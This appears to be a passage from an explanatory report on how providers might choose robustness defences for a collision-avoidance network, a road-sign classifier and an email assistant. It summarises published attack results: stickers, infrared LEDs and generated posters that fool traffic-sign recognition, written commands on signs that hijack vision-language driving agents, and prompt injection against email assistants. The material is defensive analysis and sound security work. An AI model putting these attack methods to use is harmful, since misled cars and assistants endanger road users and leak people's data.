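An assessor can't weigh a 2% success rate against a guarantee, because they describe different things. But the assessor can judge each against what an attacker usually wants, which is an interview. Company B's guarantee doesn't prevent that, since a hidden instruction can still raise the applicant's own score to 10. Company A's figure is relevant, but it depends on how good the test attacks were.

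The assessor could give both systems the same CVs, let a red team spend the same number of days on each, and count how many unqualified applicants reach the interview list. This works whatever technique the provider chose, because it measures the result in the system's actual use. The red team has to adapt its attacks to each system, or the system it knows less about will look more robust. The outcome will also depend partly on the red team's skill, so a small difference between the companies would mean little.

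Article 15 requires the assessor to decide only whether each system is good enough. This is easier than deciding which is better, but two assessors may set different standards. A common report format would reduce this risk, though someone would still have to decide what level is appropriate.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

Information that helps an assessor may also help an attacker. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured the effect of attackers knowing only whether a company has defended its model. They studied attackers who can't access the target model and so develop adversarial examples on other models, as in the sticker attacks on commercial cars.

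They ran nine attacks with 181 image classifiers, some as targets and some as the attacker's practice models. Attacks worked better when the practice model and the target were both defended or both undefended. The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs that the targets misclassified under one of the attacks.

| Attacker practised on | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended models | 58.16% | 30.01% |
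| Defended models | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If everyone knows that the target is defended, the attacker practises on defended models and the error rate is 36.41%. If the company keeps its choice of model secret, it can sometimes use an undefended one, so the attacker can't be sure which kind to practise on. In this case, a game-theory calculation shows that the company does best by using an undefended model 21.5% of the time, which lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, to 36.07%.

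Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on two datasets. Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR-10 and helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet. They conclude that transparency can conflict with security, and the results support this, but the effect is tiny. To gain from secrecy, the company would also have to leave its model undefended some of the time, which few buyers of a safety-critical product would accept.

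The same experiments found a much larger effect in testing, which came from the choice of practice models (the models used to develop an attack). The best attack developed on undefended models raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.61 points, while the best one developed on defended models raised it by 17.19. Earlier evaluations had used only undefended practice models, so they made defended models look safer than they were. An assessor testing this kind of attack should ask which practice models the provider used.

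Disclosing how a defence works can be disastrous if the defence is weak, as it was for the detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated, but it does much less harm to adversarial training. If a provider says its defence depends on secrecy, the assessor has good reason to test it harder.

Providers don't have to publish everything they show an assessor. The AI Act requires them to tell customers what level of robustness and cybersecurity to expect. The technical documentation, which covers the design in much more detail, goes to authorities that must keep it confidential.

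## Working through the choice for three systems

Article 15 leaves the choice of technique to the provider, and most published guidance does not recommend one. The six questions below illustrate one order in which a developer could consider the evidence. No standards body has adopted them, and nobody has tested whether teams that use them make better choices.

1. What can the attacker change? Defences tested only against other changes are weak candidates.
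2. What does a failure cost? If a single failure would be intolerable, a lower average error rate isn't enough, and the developer should look for a proof or a restriction.
3. Can someone write the required property formally? If not, there is nothing to verify.
4. Is the model small enough to verify? If so, and if the property is formal, verification comes first.
5. Can ordinary software restrict what the model does? If so, the developer should do that before trying to make the model itself robust.
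6. How often will the model change? Every new version needs new proofs and new attack tests, while a restriction outside the model usually survives an update.

If verification and restrictions are both impossible, adversarial training is usually the only option left. The developer then has to decide whether the added robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### An expected-loss calculation

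Suppose a system processes a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks. Without a defence, 90% of the attacks succeed. Adversarial training reduces this to 35% but lowers clean accuracy by five points. (All of these figures are invented.)

attacks prevented = 100 × (0.90 − 0.35) = 55

ordinary errors added = 999,900 × 0.05 ≈ 50,000

Adversarial training pays only if a successful attack does more than about 909 times as much harm as an ordinary error. If 1% of inputs are attacks, it prevents 5,500 attacks and adds 49,500 errors, so the ratio falls to 9. In general,

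break-even ratio = c(1 − q) / (bq),

where q is the share of inputs that are attacks, c is the loss of clean accuracy, and b is the reduction in the attack success rate.

The result depends heavily on q, which is usually the least certain of the three. The search of the AI Incident Database described earlier found no adversarial examples, but that doesn't establish how common attacks are. Instead of guessing q, a developer can estimate the harm of a successful attack and then judge whether attacks are common enough to make adversarial training worthwhile. If a successful attack is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary error, the threshold is about one input in 11,000.

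The reduction in attack success may not last either. If attackers adapt until 60% of attacks succeed, training prevents only 30, and the ratio rises from 909 to about 1,670. An average is also a poor guide when one failure could bankrupt the company or kill someone.

### The answers for each system

| Question | Collision-avoidance network | Road-sign classifier | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
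| What can the attacker change? | Another aircraft's path, or perhaps its reported position | The sign, the light on it, and other objects by the road | Any text in a message |
| What does a failure cost? | Possibly a mid-air collision | Anything from a needless stop to a crash | Possibly a leak that nobody can undo |
| Is the property formal? | Yes | Only for narrow sets of changes | For actions, but not for the meaning of text |
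| Is the model small enough? | Yes | Verifiers can run, but proofs often fail | No |
| Can software restrict it? | Hardly | Partly | Yes |
| How often does it change? | Rarely | With new software, cameras or signs | Often |

### The collision-avoidance network

The first choice is formal verification. The competition run by Ladner and colleagues showed that current programs can verify networks of this size. The competition checks only a few properties, but engineers have a much fuller specification in the table that the networks replace. It lists the right advisory for every point on a grid of distances, angles and times.

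A useful addition is a short list of the situations that the network gets wrong. Christensen and colleagues call this combination a Safety Net and build it as follows:

1. Train a small network to reproduce the table.
2. Run the network on every situation in the table.
3. Store each situation where it gives the wrong advisory, together with the right one.
4. In flight, use the stored advisory if there is one, and otherwise run the network.

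The best designs had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons each. These networks reproduced at least 97% of the table, and the list corrected the rest. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal advisories and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. A less accurate network needs a longer list, which takes more memory, but is no less safe.

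This guarantee covers only the grid points, and a real encounter will usually fall between them. An earlier version used formal verification to cover the space between the points. Its developers divided a simplified problem into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that the network's advisories were consistent with the table throughout each box. They stored the boxes where the proof failed, which took up only 162 kB and 39 kB for the two best networks. But both versions held the speeds of the two aircraft constant, and the full-specification systems cover up to 10,000 times as many situations as the tables that Christensen's team compressed. The evidence is therefore strong for prototypes but much weaker for a system that an airline could install.

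If evidence showed that attackers could falsify the other aircraft's position, the next investment should go into checking the sensors, because a correct network would only give the right advisory for an encounter that isn't happening. It would be even worse if a closed-loop test showed that the original table was unsafe, because the Safety Net reproduces the table exactly.

The choice of verifier also depends on whether the regulator asks for proof that an unsafe advisory is impossible or for a calculation of how likely one is. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), a branch-and-bound method for calculating that probability timed out on every ACAS Xu test, though two other methods produced bounds.

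### The road-sign classifier

Attackers can mislead a car's sensors in many ways that a pixel budget of 8/255 describes poorly. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving vehicles, counts 20 methods, including projecting false images onto signs and interfering with satellite positioning. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes placing a rotating display of infrared LEDs in front of a real 30 km/h sign. With the LEDs off, two classifiers read the sign correctly in every image taken from 5 to 20 metres. With them on, the attack succeeded in most tests.

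The first choice is adversarial training against stickers rather than small changes to every pixel. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) compared the two kinds of training on 40 images of stop signs with simulated stickers. Under the stronger attacks, the best network trained against small pixel changes got less than 50% right, and randomized smoothing got slightly more than 60%. A network trained on rectangular stickers covering about 5% of the image got more than 90% right. For each training image, the team moved a grey rectangle around to find the most damaging position, then ran PGD on the pixels inside it. The network's accuracy on ordinary signs of all types was about 95%, compared with nearly 99% for the undefended network, a loss close to the five points in the invented example.

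The 90% figure is probably too optimistic. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, used the same training method but attacked with four stickers, each in a damaging position, and measured a robust accuracy of 67.53%. They used different images, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the stronger attack probably explains much of the difference.

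Shua and colleagues then redesigned the signs, using symbols and colours that a network could tell apart more easily under attack, and trained on the new designs. Robust accuracy rose to 83.86%, and clean accuracy rose from 95.81% to 97.11%. People recognized the new signs about as well as the old ones. Because the redesign improved both kinds of accuracy, the only break-even calculation left is whether the gain justifies the cost of replacing a country's signs. That decision belongs to road authorities, and so far the evidence comes from synthetic images of seven signs.

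Training on stickers may not help against shadows or bright light. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) compared ten defences against shadows, light and printed patches. Nine lowered accuracy in at least one combination of attack, network and dataset. The tenth, the team's own method, LAMDA, raised accuracy in every combination, by up to 13.2 points. It trains a network to associate each sign with a written description.

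LAMDA's results are promising but don't yet justify replacing adversarial training, which the comparison left out. The team also prepared the attacks on two fixed networks and never adapted them to LAMDA. On German signs, the reported gains bring all four LAMDA networks to the same clean accuracy of 99.99%, which is surprising enough that someone should repeat the experiment.

### From the classifier to the car

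A sticker that fools the classifier may still not fool the car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites tests in which attacks fooled a component more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system. Wang and colleagues give one reason, the sign memory described earlier, and they also modelled its effect. Suppose a car has m chances to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds at each one with probability x. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time. To make the car see a false sign, it has to succeed only once:

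chance of hiding a sign = x^m

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and a false sign about 97%.

These formulas assume that the outcomes are independent, which is doubtful when a car photographs the same sticker five times in the same light. If a sticker either works during the whole approach or not at all, both chances are 50%. The true chances are probably between 50% and what the formulas give. Wang's team also applied the model to success rates they had measured at different distances. For one published pair of attacks, tested on models the attacker hadn't seen, the estimated success rate was 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for creating a false one.

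Later tests on real cars support the warning about false signs. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to design posters that look like street art or advertisements but that a car recognizes as a sign. Only 21% of the people they asked thought the image showed a real sign. In 97% of drives with two commercial cars, the posters made the car display a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing. Hiding attacks had mostly failed on the cars that Wang's team tested.

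Such a sign might make the car brake hard. In a simulator, a false stop sign made the vehicle stop in all ten runs. Older attacks never stopped it, because the vehicle recognized their signs only at short range. The evidence from real cars is limited to two models and two types of sign, on a sunny afternoon.

Ma and colleagues also tested defences that look for suspicious patches in the image:

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Real signs still detected |
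|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 44% | 4% |
| NAPGuard | 83% | 97% |

Neither NutNet nor NAPGuard is usable alone. NutNet blocks more than half of the attacks but also nearly all real signs, while NAPGuard keeps the real signs but blocks few attacks.

It is therefore useful to add a check against independent information, such as a map or the speed of surrounding traffic. The car can then reject a 5 km/h limit on a motorway as implausible without examining the poster. The check should treat the two errors differently. A car can slow down gently for a doubtful stop sign, but it shouldn't brake hard for a doubtful speed limit. The case for this check rests more on reasoning than on experiments, since the tests on the two cars don't show how well it would work.

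A developer should test the complete car before using adversarial training. If 93% of sticker attacks already fail against the complete car, as in Wang's tests, training could prevent only 7 of the 100 attacks in the invented example, and the break-even ratio rises above 7,000. Adversarial training would then be hard to justify. But in Wang's tests, two attacks fooled one of the cars every time, so a developer can't rely on results from other cars.

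### When the car can read

The choice would also change if the manufacturer replaced the classifier with a vision-language model, which can interpret a whole scene and read any text in it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked such driving agents with written commands on signs, searching for effective wording, colours, sizes and positions. Success rates reached 81.8% in tests on a driving agent and more than 87% on a real robotic vehicle.

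Training against coloured patches does little to protect a car from a sign with a written command. This problem is closer to prompt injection. The defences used for email don't transfer well, though, because an email assistant never has to obey a stranger's message, whereas a car has to obey signs that strangers put up. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected driving agent turned right because of an advertisement and, in another scene, drove past a "Road Closed" sign. A rule to ignore all text would have prevented the wrong turn, but it would also have made the agent ignore the closure sign.

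### The email assistant

The first choice is to restrict what the assistant can do. A company can start with the rule that blocks mail to any address the user hasn't approved. If the assistant has to combine several tools, a design such as CaMeL can keep strangers' text from adding actions to the plan. CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo tests.

The expected-loss formula also works for lost tasks. Suppose, roughly in line with the *AutoDojo* results, that CaMeL lowers the task completion rate by 30 percentage points and prevents half of all attacks, and that one request in 10,000 involves an attack. For CaMeL to be worth using, a successful attack then has to be about 6,000 times as bad as a failed task. If a failed task takes the user one minute to do by hand, 6,000 of them take 100 hours. Leaking a law firm's client files would easily do more harm than that, but leaking a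 restaurant's booking confirmations probably wouldn't. The restaurant could use the address rule alone, which blocks far fewer legitimate tasks.

A model trained to ignore injected instructions is a useful addition, because it may stop a stranger's email from putting false information into a summary, which restrictions on tools don't do. The evidence for this protection is weaker, because each result applies to one model and one set of attacks, and suppliers replace their models often. The company should repeat the attacks after every update, but the address rule stays the same.

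Strong evidence that a model resists adaptive attackers on its own would change the choice. GPT-5.5's perfect score without CaMeL isn't enough, because it was achieved against a fixed set of attacks. Burbano and colleagues showed one driving agent a sign that read "Proceed" while people were crossing the road, and the agent correctly stopped. When the researchers changed only the sign's colours, the agent drove on. A model would have to withstand months of attacks from people free to make such changes before a company could reasonably drop the restrictions.

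### Where the questions give no answer

The questions help least when a failure could kill someone and neither proofs nor restrictions are available. One example is a car that has to read a temporary speed limit at roadworks. The questions lead to adversarial training, but even with redesigned signs, the best network of Shua and colleagues misread about 16% of the attacked images. The manufacturer could let the car drive itself only on roads where it doesn't depend on such signs, or keep a human driver responsible. The questions don't show which of these options to choose or whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

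They also assume that the developer can settle on one main threat. Shua and colleagues defended against either stickers or small changes to all pixels, and knew of no defence that handled both. A developer who faces both could train on a mixture of the two attacks or combine two defences, but the experiments on combined defences showed that one can weaken the other. The developer can find out whether this has happened only by testing the finished system against both kinds of attack.
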